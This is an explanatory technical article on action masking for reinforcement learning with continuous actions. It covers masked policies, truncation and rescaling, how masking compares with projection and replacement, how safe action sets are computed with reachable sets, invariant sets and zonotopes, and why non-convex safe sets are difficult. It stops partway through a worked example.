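# Action masking for reinforcement learning with continuous actions: computing the safe action set and the effects on training

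## What is action masking, and what changes when actions are continuous?

Action masking is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error. Before the program picks each action, a mask removes those that are ruled out in the current situation, and the program picks from the rest. The removed actions may be irrelevant, unavailable or unsafe (*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, 2025). In a board game or video game, the mask removes moves from a list. Masking is harder for robots, drones and cars because their actions are continuous quantities, such as thrust or steering angle, which can't be listed one by one.

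### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

The agent is the learning program, and the environment is everything it acts on. At each time step, the agent receives the *state*, a description of the situation. For a car on a motorway, this might include its speed and the positions of the vehicles around it. The agent then chooses an *action*, such as a steering angle, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a *reward*, a number that scores the step. The *policy*, written $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$, is the rule for choosing an action in each state, usually a neural network with adjustable parameters $\theta$. A stochastic policy assigns probabilities to actions and draws one at random, while a deterministic policy always gives the same action for the same state.

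Training adjusts $\theta$ to raise the expected return, which is the sum of future rewards with the later ones discounted. With a discount factor of 0.99, to take an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a reward of 1 that arrives 15 steps from now counts as 0.86. A second network, the *critic*, learns to estimate the return that the policy can expect from a given state. The *advantage* $A(s,a)$ is the amount by which action $a$ beats the policy's average action in state $s$. These pieces meet in the policy gradient, the direction in which to change $\theta$:

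$$\nabla_\theta J(\pi_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,A(s,a)\big]$$

Here $J$ is the expected return, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the states and actions that the policy produces. The factor $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$, the *score function*, points in the direction that makes action $a$ more probable. Weighting it by the advantage makes better-than-average actions more probable and worse ones less probable. If the policy is a Gaussian (a bell curve) with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the score with respect to the mean is $(a-\mu)/\sigma^2$, so a better-than-average action above the mean increases the mean.

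The average in the formula assumes that the actions came from the current policy. *On-policy* algorithms respect this by collecting experience, learning from it and then throwing it away. *Off-policy* algorithms keep old experience in a store and go on reusing it, which, as *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) explains, lets them learn from fewer interactions. Four algorithms matter for what follows:

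- PPO (proximal policy optimisation) has a stochastic policy and is on-policy; it limits how far one update can move the policy.
- A2C (advantage actor-critic) has a stochastic policy and is on-policy; it averages gradients from several copies of the environment running in parallel.
- SAC (soft actor-critic) has a stochastic policy and is off-policy; its objective includes a term that keeps the policy random.
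- TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient) has a deterministic policy and is off-policy; it trains two critics and uses the more pessimistic estimate.

TD3 cannot use the formula above because its policy is deterministic and has no action probabilities. Its critics estimate the return $Q(s,a)$ for a state and an action, and each policy update moves the policy's output in the direction that increases $Q$. Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, traces SAC back to DDPG, which is also TD3's predecessor.

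### Masking a list of actions

Suppose the car on the motorway has four manoeuvres to choose from, and there are vehicles alongside it on both sides. Both lane changes would end in a collision, so the mask forbids them. Their probabilities go to zero, and the two that survive grow until they add up to one again:

| Manoeuvre | Probability from the policy network | Allowed? | Probability after masking |
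|---|---|---|---|
| Keep lane | 0.4 | yes | 0.8 |
| Brake | 0.1 | yes | 0.2 |
| Change left | 0.3 | no | 0 |
| Change right | 0.2 | no | 0 |

Keeping the lane was four times as probable as braking before the mask, and it still is.

To write this as a formula one needs a verdict on each action. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a safety function $\varphi(s,a)$, which equals 1 if a verification procedure has proved action $a$ safe in state $s$, and 0 otherwise. "Safe" means more here than avoiding a collision in the next instant. Accelerating towards a queue of stopped traffic may be harmless for half a second and still leave the car with no way to brake in time. A safe action keeps the system within its limits now and also leaves some way to stay within them later. The actions with $\varphi(s,a)=1$ form the verified safe action set $\mathcal{A}_\varphi(s)$.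 This set may omit actions that are in fact safe but that the procedure could not prove safe. It contains no unsafe ones. The masked policy is then

$$\pi_m(a\mid s)=\frac{\varphi(s,a)\,\pi(a\mid s)}{\sum_{a'\in\mathcal{A}_\varphi(s)}\pi(a'\mid s)}$$

The denominator, the *normalising constant*, is the probability that the original policy gave to the allowed actions, which is 0.5 for the car.

Masking takes a line or two of code. The network's last layer produces one unnormalised score per action, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Programmers first replace the scores of forbidden actions with a huge negative number, such as minus one hundred million, so that softmax gives those actions a probability of effectively zero. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) works through this procedure on a toy problem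 with four actions and proves that the masked policy still has a valid policy gradient.

Huang and Ontañón studied masking in strategy games. The video game Dota 2 has 1,837,080 possible actions, most of them useless at any given moment. For example, an agent cannot buy an item without enough gold. In the small strategy game they used for their experiments, the agent must first choose a square on the map to select one of its units, and usually only two squares hold a unit it can command. A random choice selects one of these squares with probability 0.125 on a 4 by 4 map and 0.0034 on a 24 by 24 map. Without a mask, an untrained agent on the larger map spends nearly all its time choosing squares that hold no unit it can command.

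Masking this way requires checking each action separately, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of actions. *VAM* (2026), which trains a language model on chess with masks, also requires an environment that can list the admissible moves in every position. This is easy in chess, but the possible angles of a steering wheel can't all be listed because they are continuous.

### Why the recipe fails for a continuum

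Suppose the car can now choose any steering value between −1 (full left) and 1 (full right), and that values from −0.4 to 0.4 are currently safe. There are infinitely many values, so they can't be checked one by one. A grid would reduce them to a finite list, but grids grow quickly with the number of action dimensions. With 20 settings for each of a robot arm's six joints, there are 64 million combinations. A coarser grid can reduce performance, since the best action may lie between two grid points. Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024) warn in *Excluding the Irrelevant* that discretising may make the optimal policy unreachable. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues cite a driving experiment in which an agent with a discrete mask reached the goal less often than one with continuous actions. They suspect this was because the discrete agent had only three actions to choose from.

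The alternative is to treat the safe actions as a region and prove that all the actions in it are safe at once. For the steering wheel, the region is described by its lower and upper limits. With several actuators, the region has several dimensions, and the verification procedure has to find its shape or a simpler shape inside it.

The policy is another problem. For continuous actions, PPO and SAC usually use a network that outputs the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian, which gives some probability to every interval of the number line. If the safe actions lie between −0.4 and 0.4, a Gaussian with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 puts about 34% of draws above the safe range and 12% below it, so nearly half are unsafe. Training can narrow the Gaussian but can never bring the unsafe share to zero. With the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.1, about 2% of draws are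 still unsafe, and the chance of at least one unsafe draw in 50 steps is roughly two in three.

Practitioners already have several ways to keep a Gaussian policy's actions within fixed limits. They can clip the sampled action, so that 1.3 becomes 1. According to *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (2026), clipping changes the action that the environment receives and can bias the gradient. SAC instead passes the sample through a smooth S-shaped function, but this makes gradients fade near the limits, one of several defects that *Beyond Distributions* (2025) lists. A third option is to replace the Gaussian with a Beta distribution, which is defined on a bounded interval. In their standard form, all three methods enforce only a fixed range, such as −1 to 1 for the steering wheel, whereas the safe range changes with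 the traffic and, with more than one actuator, need not be a box.

What about renormalising, as in the table? In principle the formula carries over, with an integral in place of the sum:

$$\pi_m(a\mid s)=\frac{\varphi(s,a)\,\pi(a\mid s)}{\int_{\mathcal{A}_\varphi(s)}\pi(a'\mid s)\,da'}$$

The result is the *truncated policy*, the bell curve with its tails cut off and the middle scaled up. In the steering example, the integral is about 0.54, which any statistics library can compute. For an irregular region in several dimensions, the integral has no closed form, so Stolz and colleagues used numerical approximation both to compute it and to draw samples. The formula does not apply to TD3, because a deterministic policy has no distribution to truncate.

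One can also leave the distribution alone and remap its output. When Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues reviewed 47 works on reinforcement learning with hard safety guarantees, they found action masking only for discrete actions, and so they proposed a continuous version themselves. It stretches or shrinks the full action range onto the safe one:

$$\tilde a=(a-a_{\min})\,\frac{\tilde a_{\max}-\tilde a_{\min}}{a_{\max}-a_{\min}}+\tilde a_{\min}$$

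Here $a$ is the *raw action* that the policy network outputs, and $\tilde a$ is the *executed action* that reaches the environment. Bounds without a tilde are for the full action range, and bounds with a tilde are for the safe range. For the steering wheel, the formula reduces to $\tilde a=0.4a$. A raw action of 1 becomes 0.4, the edge of the safe range, and a raw action of 0.2 becomes 0.08, even though it was already safe. This mask therefore changes nearly every action, whereas truncation would have left 0.2 unchanged. It also restricts the safe set severely, to boxes that are aligned with the axes and have the same centre as the full action range.

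### Masking, projection and replacement

Masking is one of three ways to keep unsafe actions from reaching the environment. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues distinguish them by what they do to the agent's choice. If the possible actions are a sheet of white paper with the safe ones shaded grey, the agent's choice is a dot on the sheet.

Under *action replacement*, the agent can choose any action. If the action is unsafe, a safety layer replaces it with a safe one, either chosen by a backup controller or picked at random. Under *action projection*, the agent can also choose any action, but the safety layer changes an unsafe action to the nearest safe one, which lies on the boundary of the safe set. Under *action masking*, the policy can only choose safe actions.

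The three methods change the distribution of actions differently, as the steering example shows. Projection moves the 34% of draws above 0.4 to exactly 0.4 and the 12% below −0.4 to exactly −0.4, and leaves the rest unchanged. Replacement with random safe actions spreads the unsafe 46% evenly between −0.4 and 0.4, which adds exploration in that range and weakens any preference the policy had. Replacement with a backup action, such as steering straight ahead, moves the entire 46% to one point. A mask that truncates the distribution does not concentrate draws on single points. The rescaling mask doesn't either, except for raw actions below −1 or above 1, which need clipping or squashing first.

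The concentration of projected actions at the edge of the safe set can be a practical nuisance. Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *X-Safe*, a safeguard for robot arms, point out that projection would often leave the arm very close to a collision, where a manipulation policy has difficulty navigating. Their safeguard instead keeps the direction of an unsafe movement and shortens it in proportion to the room available.

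*X-Safe* also shows that the border between the categories is less sharp than the picture suggests. It corrects movements proposed by an already trained policy, so it acts after the policy, as projection does. Beaudin and colleagues still count it as masking because it contracts the whole range of possible movements into the safe region. The rescaling formula also operates on an action that the network has already produced. During training, a better test is whether the safety step is treated as part of the environment or part of the policy. In the experiments of Stolz and colleagues, replacement is part of the environment, so the learning algorithm doesn't need to account for it, whereas the masks are part of the policy and must be included in the policy gradient calculation.

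Masking also requires the most from the verification procedure. Replacement needs only one safe action per state, and projection needs the safe set in a form that an optimisation routine can search for the closest point. Masking needs the whole safe set, or a large part of it, because an agent limited to a few verified actions has little to explore and cannot find out which action is best. This probably partly explains why projection, according to Beaudin and colleagues, is still the dominant approach when actions are continuous.

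### Safe actions and merely relevant ones

The formulas above apply whatever the reason for excluding an action. Stolz and colleagues therefore use the term *relevant* actions. They call an action irrelevant if it is physically impossible, forbidden by a formal rule, or plainly counterproductive for the task, and they treat a set of verified safe actions as one kind of relevant set. In three of their four test environments, the mask is there for safety. It keeps a simulated vehicle from hitting an obstacle, or a simulated quadrotor within a set of states from which it can always recover. In the fourth, a two-legged walking robot called Walker2D, the mask represents the limits of the motors' power supply. It is the same in every state and is not meant to prevent falls.

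Wrongly allowing an action is more serious for a safety mask than for a relevance mask, because an unsafe action may break something while a pointless one only wastes a step. A safety mask therefore needs a proof that the actions it allows are safe, whereas a rule of thumb is enough for a relevance mask. The proof requires a model that covers everything the real system might do, including its response to disturbances. Wrongly excluding a good action has the same effect with either mask, since the agent cannot learn an action it is never allowed to take.

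A safety mask also has to stay in place during both training and use, because the guarantee that Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues describe holds only while the safety function sits between the agent and the environment. Engineers can treat a relevance mask as a training aid and consider removing it later. Safety masking differs from the more common practice of subtracting a penalty from the reward after each violation, because an agent has to commit violations to learn from the penalties. That is tolerable in a simulator but much less so with a real car.

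Masking continuous actions raises two questions. The first is how to compute the safe region from a model of the system, quickly enough to repeat at every step. The second is how restricting the agent to that region affects learning. Suppose the policy draws a steering value of 0.6 and the rescaling mask changes it to 0.24 before it reaches the wheels. The reward is for steering at 0.24, but the bell curve's score function is still evaluated at 0.6, so it is not obvious whether the resulting gradient points in the right direction.

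## How is a set of safe actions computed from a model of the system?

A car at position 5 metres is driving at 2 metres per second straight towards a wall at position 10 metres. Once a second, the agent chooses an acceleration between −1 and 1 m/s², which the car holds until the next choice. Which accelerations are safe?

None of these actions causes a crash within the next second. Even at full acceleration, the car only gets to 7.5 metres. But it is then moving at 3 metres per second and needs 3²/2 = 4.5 metres to stop at full braking, with only 2.5 metres left. Checking only one second ahead would therefore allow full acceleration, which makes a crash unavoidable.

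A better check is whether the car could still stop afterwards. After one second at acceleration $a$, the car is at $7+a/2$ metres and its speed is $2+a$. Full braking then takes it another $(2+a)^2/2$ metres, so it stops in time if

$$7+\frac{a}{2}+\frac{(2+a)^2}{2}\le 10$$

This simplifies to $a^2+5a-2\le 0$, which holds for accelerations up to 0.37. The safe action set is therefore [−1, 0.37].

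So far the model has been exact. Suppose now that wind and slopes can change the car's acceleration by up to 0.1 in either direction. In the worst case, the car gains an extra 0.1 m/s of speed in the first second and afterwards brakes at only 0.9 m/s². The condition becomes

$$7+\frac{a+0.1}{2}+\frac{(2.1+a)^2}{1.8}\le 10$$

and the safe action set shrinks to about [−1, 0.17]. The upper limit has dropped by 0.2, twice the size of the disturbance. Half of the drop comes from the first second and half from the weaker braking later on.

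### Reachable sets and invariant sets

A formula for the car's stopping distance can be used to determine when it can still stop in time. A drone has no such formula, so engineers use two kinds of set instead.

The *reachable set* contains every state the system could be in after a given time, over all allowed disturbances. If the agent chooses an acceleration of 0 for the disturbed car, the reachable set after one second has positions from 6.95 to 7.05 metres and speeds from 1.9 to 2.1 metres per second. For most nonlinear systems, the reachable set can't be computed exactly, so software computes a somewhat larger set that is certain to contain it. The extra states can make a safe action look unsafe, but they can't make an unsafe action look safe.

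A *robust control invariant set* is a set of states from which some action keeps the system inside the set under every disturbance within the assumed bounds. For the disturbed car, with position $x$ and speed $v$, the states with $x+v^2/1.8\le 10$ form such a set, because full braking always keeps the car in it. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025) gives three conditions. The system must be back in the set at the end of each time step, it must not violate any limit during the step, and the actuators must be able to deliver the actions. The second condition matters because a digital controller measures the system only at intervals, and a drone could cross a limit and come back between two measurements.

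With such a set $\mathcal{S}_r$ in hand, one step of look-ahead is enough after all. An action is safe if every state it can lead to lies in $\mathcal{S}_r$:

$$\mathcal{A}_s(s)=\{a\in\mathcal{A}:\ \mathcal{R}_{\Delta t}(s,a)\subseteq\mathcal{S}_r\}$$

Here $\mathcal{R}_{\Delta t}(s,a)$ is the reachable set after one time step, and the system must also respect the limits during that step. In each of those next states, some action again keeps the system in $\mathcal{S}_r$, so by induction it can stay there for all future steps.

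The classic method for finding an invariant set starts with all states that are within the limits and removes every state from which no action is sure to keep the system in the set. Each removal can make other states unsafe, so the method repeats until there are no more states to remove. For example, if the undisturbed car accelerates at 0.8 metres per second squared, a second later it is at 7.4 metres, moving at 2.8 metres per second. A second of full braking takes it to 9.7 metres at 1.8 metres per second, and then it hits the wall whatever the agent does. The first round removes the state at 9.7 metres. The second round removes the state at 7.4 metres, because every action there leads either into the wall or to a state already removed.

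On a finite grid of states, this procedure always ends with the largest invariant set, but the grid can be too large to compute with. The 3D quadrotor that Stolz and colleagues used has twelve state variables, and dividing each into 100 intervals would make 10²⁴ cells.

Schäfer, Gruber and Althoff, in *Scalable Computation of Robust Control Invariant Sets of Nonlinear Systems*, avoid the grid by looking for an invariant set of a particular shape, a *zonotope*. A zonotope has a centre $c$ and a list of vectors called generators, which are the columns of a matrix $G$:

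$$\langle c,G\rangle=\{c+G\beta:\ |\beta_i|\le 1\}$$

Each point in the set is the centre plus a sum of the generators, each multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. In the plane, two generators give a parallelogram and three give a hexagon. The algorithm starts with a guess around a steady state, such as a drone hovering, and stretches or shrinks the generators by solving a series of convex optimisation problems. The set's volume never decreases from one round to the next. Because these rounds use approximate reachable sets, the algorithm then checks the result with reachable sets that are certain to contain every state the system can reach. If the check fails, it allows for more error and tries again.

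Schäfer and Althoff (2024) report in *Computing Robust Control Invariant Sets of Nonlinear Systems Using Polynomial Controller Synthesis* that this method works for systems with up to 20 state variables and takes a couple of minutes. They add that the resulting sets are smaller than they could be because the centre is fixed and the method treats the dynamics as linear plus an error. Their newer algorithm relaxes both restrictions and finds larger sets, in examples with up to ten variables. Either computation can run once, before training starts.

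### Checking one action or describing all of them

Once an invariant set is available, checking a single action is fairly easy and only requires computing the action's reachable set and testing whether it lies inside the invariant set. This check is enough for action replacement.

In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness*, Hadjiloizou, Welle and colleagues (2026) built a check of this kind for a small real drone. An action passes if the states it can lead to contain no obstacle and the drone could return from all of them to its present state. Otherwise, a conventional controller takes over for that step. The check needs no invariant set computed in advance because the drone starts in a safe state and can always go back.

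For projection, *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) searches for the closest safe action under the constraint that the reachable set lies inside the invariant set, so the full set of safe actions never has to be computed.

Masking requires the set of safe actions. For the car, one number describes this set, but with several actuators, the limit on one action depends on the values of the others.

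### When the safe action set is convex

The search is much easier if the safe action set is convex, meaning it contains the line segment between any two of its points. The set is always convex if the dynamics are linear and the safe states and available actions each form a convex set.

Let the next state be $s'=Ms+Ba+w$, where $M$ and $B$ are matrices and $w$ is a disturbance from a known set. Take two safe actions $a_1$ and $a_2$ and any mixture of them, $a=\lambda a_1+(1-\lambda)a_2$ with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The mixture is an available action because the available actions form a convex set. For every disturbance $w$,

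$$Ms+Ba+w=\lambda\,(Ms+Ba_1+w)+(1-\lambda)\,(Ms+Ba_2+w)$$

Both bracketed terms are safe states because $a_1$ and $a_2$ are safe against every disturbance. The set of safe states is convex, so the mixture of the two terms is also a safe state. This holds for every $w$, so $a$ is safe.

Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025) prove the same result for zonotopes in *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The argument relies on the same $w$ appearing in both brackets, so the set of possible disturbances must not depend on the action. For a nonlinear system, the error of a linear model usually grows with the distance from the linearisation point, so a single error bound has to cover all available actions. The safe states must also form a convex set, which they don't if there is an obstacle in the middle.

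### Computing the region with a cone program

Stolz and colleagues use this convexity to compute a safe region in every state the agent visits. For their quadrotors, they start from a robust control invariant set represented as a zonotope and then compute the region in five steps.

1. **Linearise the dynamics.** Near the current state, the linear model $s'=Ms+Ba+w'$ replaces the true dynamics. The term $w'$ covers the real disturbance and the error of the linear model. It also covers the curvature of the path between two time steps, so that it is enough to check where the system ends up.

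2. **Choose a template.** The region will be a zonotope $\langle c,\tilde G\,\mathrm{diag}(p)\rangle$. The designer fixes the directions of its generators, the columns of $\tilde G$, in advance. The optimisation chooses the centre $c$ and a positive scale $p_i$ for each generator. The 2D quadrotor, a drone that moves in a vertical plane and has two thrusts, gets three generators: (1, 1) changes both thrusts together, (1, −1) raises one and lowers the other, and (1, 0) changes only the first.

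3. **Write down the reachable set.** Zonotopes make this easy. Multiplying one by a matrix multiplies its centre and generators, and adding two zonotopes adds their centres and pools their generators. From a known state $s$, the reachable set therefore has the centre $Ms+Bc+c_w$ and the generators $[B\tilde G\,\mathrm{diag}(p),\ G_w]$, where $c_w$ and $G_w$ describe the disturbance. These expressions are linear in $c$ and $p$.

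4. **Require containment.** The reachable set has to lie inside the invariant set, and the region itself has to lie within the limits of the actuators. A zonotope $\langle c_1,G_1\rangle$ lies inside $\langle c_2,G_2\rangle$ if there are a matrix $\Gamma$ and a vector $\beta$ with

$$G_1=G_2\Gamma,\qquad c_2-c_1=G_2\beta,\qquad \big\|[\Gamma\ \ \beta]\big\|_\infty\le 1$$

The first two equations express the inner generators, and the offset between the centres, as linear combinations of the outer generators. The last condition requires the absolute values of the coefficients on each outer generator to sum to at most one. Together, these conditions can be written as linear constraints.

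5. **Make the region as large as possible.** The solver maximises the geometric mean of the scales, $(p_1p_2\cdots p_P)^{1/P}$, where $P$ is the number of generators.

The result is an *exponential cone program*, a type of convex problem that standard solvers handle efficiently. Maximising the true volume would take much more computation, because the volume of a zonotope in $n$ dimensions is a sum with one determinant for every choice of $n$ generators. For the walking robot, Stolz and colleagues use a zonotope with 36 generators in six dimensions, so the sum would have almost two million determinants.

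### Where safe actions get lost

The region that comes out is an *inner approximation*. It lies wholly inside the true safe action set but does not fill it. Each part of the computation contributes to the loss:

| Part of the computation | Why it loses safe actions |
|---|---|
| Invariant set | A single zonotope omits some states that the system could recover from, and with them the actions that lead there |
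| Disturbance bound | It assumes the worst case at every step, including the worst error of the linear model |
| Containment test | It can reject a zonotope that does fit, because an exact test is too expensive |
| Template | The region has to be symmetric about its centre, with generators in the chosen directions |
| Measure of size | The largest geometric mean need not give the largest volume |

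A made-up example with the 2D quadrotor illustrates the last two losses. The two thrusts are measured from their values at hover, and they are safe as long as neither their sum nor their difference exceeds 2 in magnitude. The safe set is then a diamond with an area of 8, which the template can match exactly with scales of 1, 1 and 0. But a scale of 0 makes the geometric mean 0, so the solver sets all three scales to 2/3 instead. The result is a hexagon with an area of 7.1, which excludes 11% of the safe actions.

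A box does worse, because the largest axis-aligned box that fits in the diamond has an area of 4, half the diamond's area. If tilting is the greater danger and the difference has to stay below 0.2, the safe set becomes a thin diagonal strip, and the largest such box covers only 5% of it.

This coupling between the thrusts caused problems in practice. When Stolz and colleagues restricted the region for the 2D quadrotor to boxes, the optimisation problem often had no solution. They attributed this to the poor fit between the boxes and the safe set. That can hardly be the whole explanation, because a box that can move and shrink will fit inside the safe set around any interior point. A further restriction probably contributed, such as the fixed centre that the older rescaling mask requires.

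Fixing the interval's centre can lead the car to a state where the mask has no solution. Without disturbances, the largest safe interval centred on 0 is [−0.37, 0.37], which already excludes hard braking. If the agent then picks 0.37, the only safe action in the next second is full braking, and any interval centred on 0 that contains full braking also contains unsafe actions. However, Stolz and colleagues use a box without difficulty for the 3D quadrotor, where each of the four actions drives a separate motion, either the vertical acceleration or a rotation about one axis.

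A zonotope is symmetric even if its centre can move. Walter and colleagues point out that this symmetry is a drawback near the edge of the action range, where the short distance to the boundary on one side also limits how far the region extends on the other. For a triangular safe set, the largest symmetric shape covers only two-thirds of the area. They also note that the geometric mean matches the volume only if the generators are at right angles, and otherwise favours round regions over elongated ones. In *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions*, Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2026) find the largest box inside a convex safe set by maximising the geometric mean of its side lengths, which for a box gives the same answer as maximising the volume.

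The regions that Stolz and colleagues computed covered on average 28% of the action range for the 2D quadrotor and 25% for the 3D one. Some of the excluded actions are unsafe, and others are safe but were lost in the approximation. The percentages don't separate the two, so it is hard to say how much of the safe set the approximation removes in a real task.

Data can reduce the loss from the disturbance bound more directly than the other losses. Hadjiloizou and colleagues' drone starts with a pessimistic bound. As it flies, a regression model learns to predict the mean and standard deviation of the disturbances in the next few steps, and the safety check uses the mean plus or minus three standard deviations. They tested this in an artificial canyon that narrows along the way, so that air pushed back by the walls disturbs the drone more and more. The learned bounds made the check less restrictive,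 with no reported loss of safety.

However, the guarantee is weaker. If the disturbances follow a normal distribution, about one in 370 lies outside three standard deviations, and the model does not account for a person suddenly pushing the drone. A fixed bound can also be wrong, but it can include a generous margin.

### Barrier functions and predictive control

Control engineers have two other common ways to turn limits on the state into limits on the action. According to Krasowski and colleagues, both are used mainly for projection.

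A *control barrier function* $h(s)$ is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. An action is acceptable if it does not make $h$ fall too fast:

$$\nabla h(s)^\top\big(m(s)+b(s)\,a\big)\ge-\alpha\big(h(s)\big)$$

For a system whose dynamics are linear in the action, the bracket is the rate at which the state changes. The function $\alpha$ is increasing with $\alpha(0)=0$, so $h$ may not decrease on the boundary, where $h=0$. For a given state, the condition is one linear inequality in $a$. Several such inequalities, together with the actuator limits, define a convex region with flat sides, so no template or containment test is needed.

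For the undisturbed car, $h$ can be $10-x-v^2/2$, the distance that would remain after full braking. With $\alpha(h)=h$, the inequality allows accelerations up to 0.5 in the starting state. The true limit is only 0.37, and a car that held 0.5 for a whole second would not be able to stop before 10.4 metres. The condition is correct for a controller that rechecks it continuously, but this one acts only once a second. *Computing Safe Control Inputs using Discrete-Time Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2025) avoids this problem by working in discrete time. It replaces the safe set with a convex subset that depends on the current state, and defines the set of inputs that keep the system safe from one step to the next. Finding a suitable $h$ is the hard part of all these methods, particularly when obstacles move.

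*Model predictive control* treats an action as safe if some plan of further actions keeps the system within all limits and ends in a known invariant set. For the car, the plan could be to brake fully, and the invariant set could be all positions in front of the wall at zero speed. The invariant set can be small and simple because only the end of the plan has to lie in it. If the controller can't find a new plan at some step, it continues with the previous one. This method defines the safe action set only implicitly, as all first actions for which such a plan exists. Projection can use this implicit definition because the solver can search for the action and the plan together, but a mask needs an explicit set.

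*Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) combines these approaches by building a barrier function from any invariant set. The set can be a polytope, a zonotope or the implicit set of states from which predictive control finds a plan, and the paper derives convex constraints for each. The resulting filter corrects one action at a time, so it is closer to projection than to masking.

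### Faster and more trustworthy sets

Solving a cone program at every step slows training considerably. An invariant set computed in advance goes out of date when conditions change, for instance when a road becomes slippery. Several recent methods speed up either solving the cone program or computing the invariant set.

Safe sets can now be computed for large linear systems. *Projection-free computation of robust controllable sets with constrained zonotopes* (Vinod, Weiss and Di Cairano, 2024) computes the states from which a system can reach a target despite disturbances. It represents these sets as constrained zonotopes, which are zonotopes with extra linear equations and need not be symmetric. The method replaces the optimisation with closed-form approximations and least-squares problems, and handles a system with 100 state variables over 20 steps in under 15 seconds.

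*Real-Time Synthesis of Robust Controlled Invariant Sets for Monotone Systems* (Sonmez, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) also uses a grid, but for systems with a helpful ordering. In one example, a car follows another, and a safe situation stays safe if the gap is larger, the following car is slower or the car in front is faster. The method therefore only needs to store the threshold between safe and unsafe values of one variable for each combination of the others. A binary search finds each threshold, and all the searches can run in parallel. On a three-dimensional grid with a billion cells, the computation takes less than 50 milliseconds, which is fast enough to repeat while driving. If stronger acceleration is also never safer than weaker acceleration, the safe actions in each state are all those up to some limit, as with the car and the wall. The method doesn't help with systems that lack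 such an ordering, which include most drones and robot arms.

One type of mask needs only a central point of the safe set and the distance from that point to the boundary in one direction, so the full set need not be computed. Walter and colleagues find an approximate centre by moving from the unsafe action to the nearest safe one, continuing in a straight line to the far side of the safe set, and taking the midpoint. This requires a quadratic program, which takes less computation than the cone program. But the agents learned worse policies with it. The average return on a quadrotor task was −432, against −251 with a zonotope, and the gap was much wider in an energy management task. The quality of the centre may not be the only cause, because the midpoint method also left safe actions unchanged, while the zonotope method moved them.

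Another shortcut is to sample actions. *Trusted Polytopic Action Sets for Fast Planning in Underactuated Systems* (2026) starts from a nominal action that is known to work, tries others around it, and cuts away a slice of the action space wherever a sample fails. The remaining region is convex with flat sides. It is only roughly an inner approximation because it can still contain unacceptable actions that lie between samples, so the method suits relevance masks but not safety masks.

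Even the careful methods rely on software that could contain mistakes. Hellwig and colleagues observe that no zonotope-based tool for computing reachable sets has been formally verified, and that rounding errors alone could invalidate a result. They therefore check each result instead of verifying the program. A fast numerical solver looks for numbers that prove containment, much like $\Gamma$ and $\beta$ in the cone program, and the theorem prover KeYmaera X then confirms that they do. The solver doesn't have to be trusted because its output is checked, and checking the numbers is much faster than finding them.

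## Why is the safe action set often non-convex, and why is that hard?

A box or a zonotope can describe a safe action set exactly only if the set is convex, and many safe action sets are not. Suppose an agent at the origin of a plane chooses a move $(x,y)$ as its action, with each coordinate between −1 and 1. A round obstacle with a radius of 0.5 is centred at (1.2, 0). For simplicity, we treat a move as safe if its end point is outside the obstacle.

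The moves to (1, 0.6) and (1, −0.6) are both safe, because they end 0.63 from the obstacle's centre. The point halfway between them, (1, 0), is only 0.2 from the centre, so that move ends in a collision. The safe set is a square of area 4 with a bite of area 0.20 missing from its right-hand side, which leaves an area of 3.80.

To avoid the obstacle, a convex region must also exclude some safe actions. The largest such region is the part of the square with $x\le 0.7$, which has an area of 3.40. It excludes 11% of the safe actions, including (1, 0.6) and (1, −0.6), which would start to take the agent around the obstacle.

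A safe set can also consist of separate pieces. Suppose a car is driving towards an obstacle. Steering values from −1 to −0.3 take it past on the left, values from 0.4 to 1 take it past on the right, and values in between cause a collision. The two pieces have a total length of 1.3, but the longest safe interval, [−1, −0.3], has a length of only 0.7. The longest piece can change from one moment to the next. If the obstacle drifts slightly to the left, the pieces become [−1, −0.4] and [0.3, 1], and a mask that always takes the longest interval would force a car that is already passing on the left to steer right.

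### Obstacles, nonlinear dynamics and time steps

A convex obstacle with flat sides is an intersection of half-spaces, because its points lie on the inner side of every side. A point is outside the obstacle if it lies beyond at least one side, so the region outside is a union of half-spaces, which usually isn't convex. Choices in time have the same either-or form. A car that would reach a junction at the same moment as another can accelerate and pass in front or brake and pass behind, but it can't keep its speed.

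Nonlinear dynamics can split the safe action set into separate pieces even if the set of safe states is convex. For example, suppose a robot drives exactly one metre in a heading of its choice, with a long wall 0.7 metres in front of it. The safe positions form a half-plane, which is convex. A heading of $\phi$ degrees takes the robot $\cos\phi$ metres forwards, so it has to turn by at least 46 degrees to either side. Headings of −60 and 60 degrees are both safe, but their average, 0 degrees, leads into the wall. If the robot instead chose how far to move forwards and sideways, the safe action set would be convex. Convexity therefore depends partly on how the designer defines the actions.

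Both causes appear in an example from Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection*. The system has two state variables and two actions, with $u_1$ between −1 and 0 and $u_2$ between 0 and 2:

$$\dot x_1=4+2x_2u_1+w_1,\qquad \dot x_2=1.7+u_1u_2$$

If it starts at the origin and holds its actions for one second, it ends at $x_1=4+1.7u_1+u_1^2u_2$ and $x_2=1.7+u_1u_2$, apart from a disturbance of at most 0.01. The unsafe region contains the states where $4x_1+x_2\ge 14$ and $x_1+4x_2\ge 8$. Three actions with $u_1=-0.6$ show what happens:

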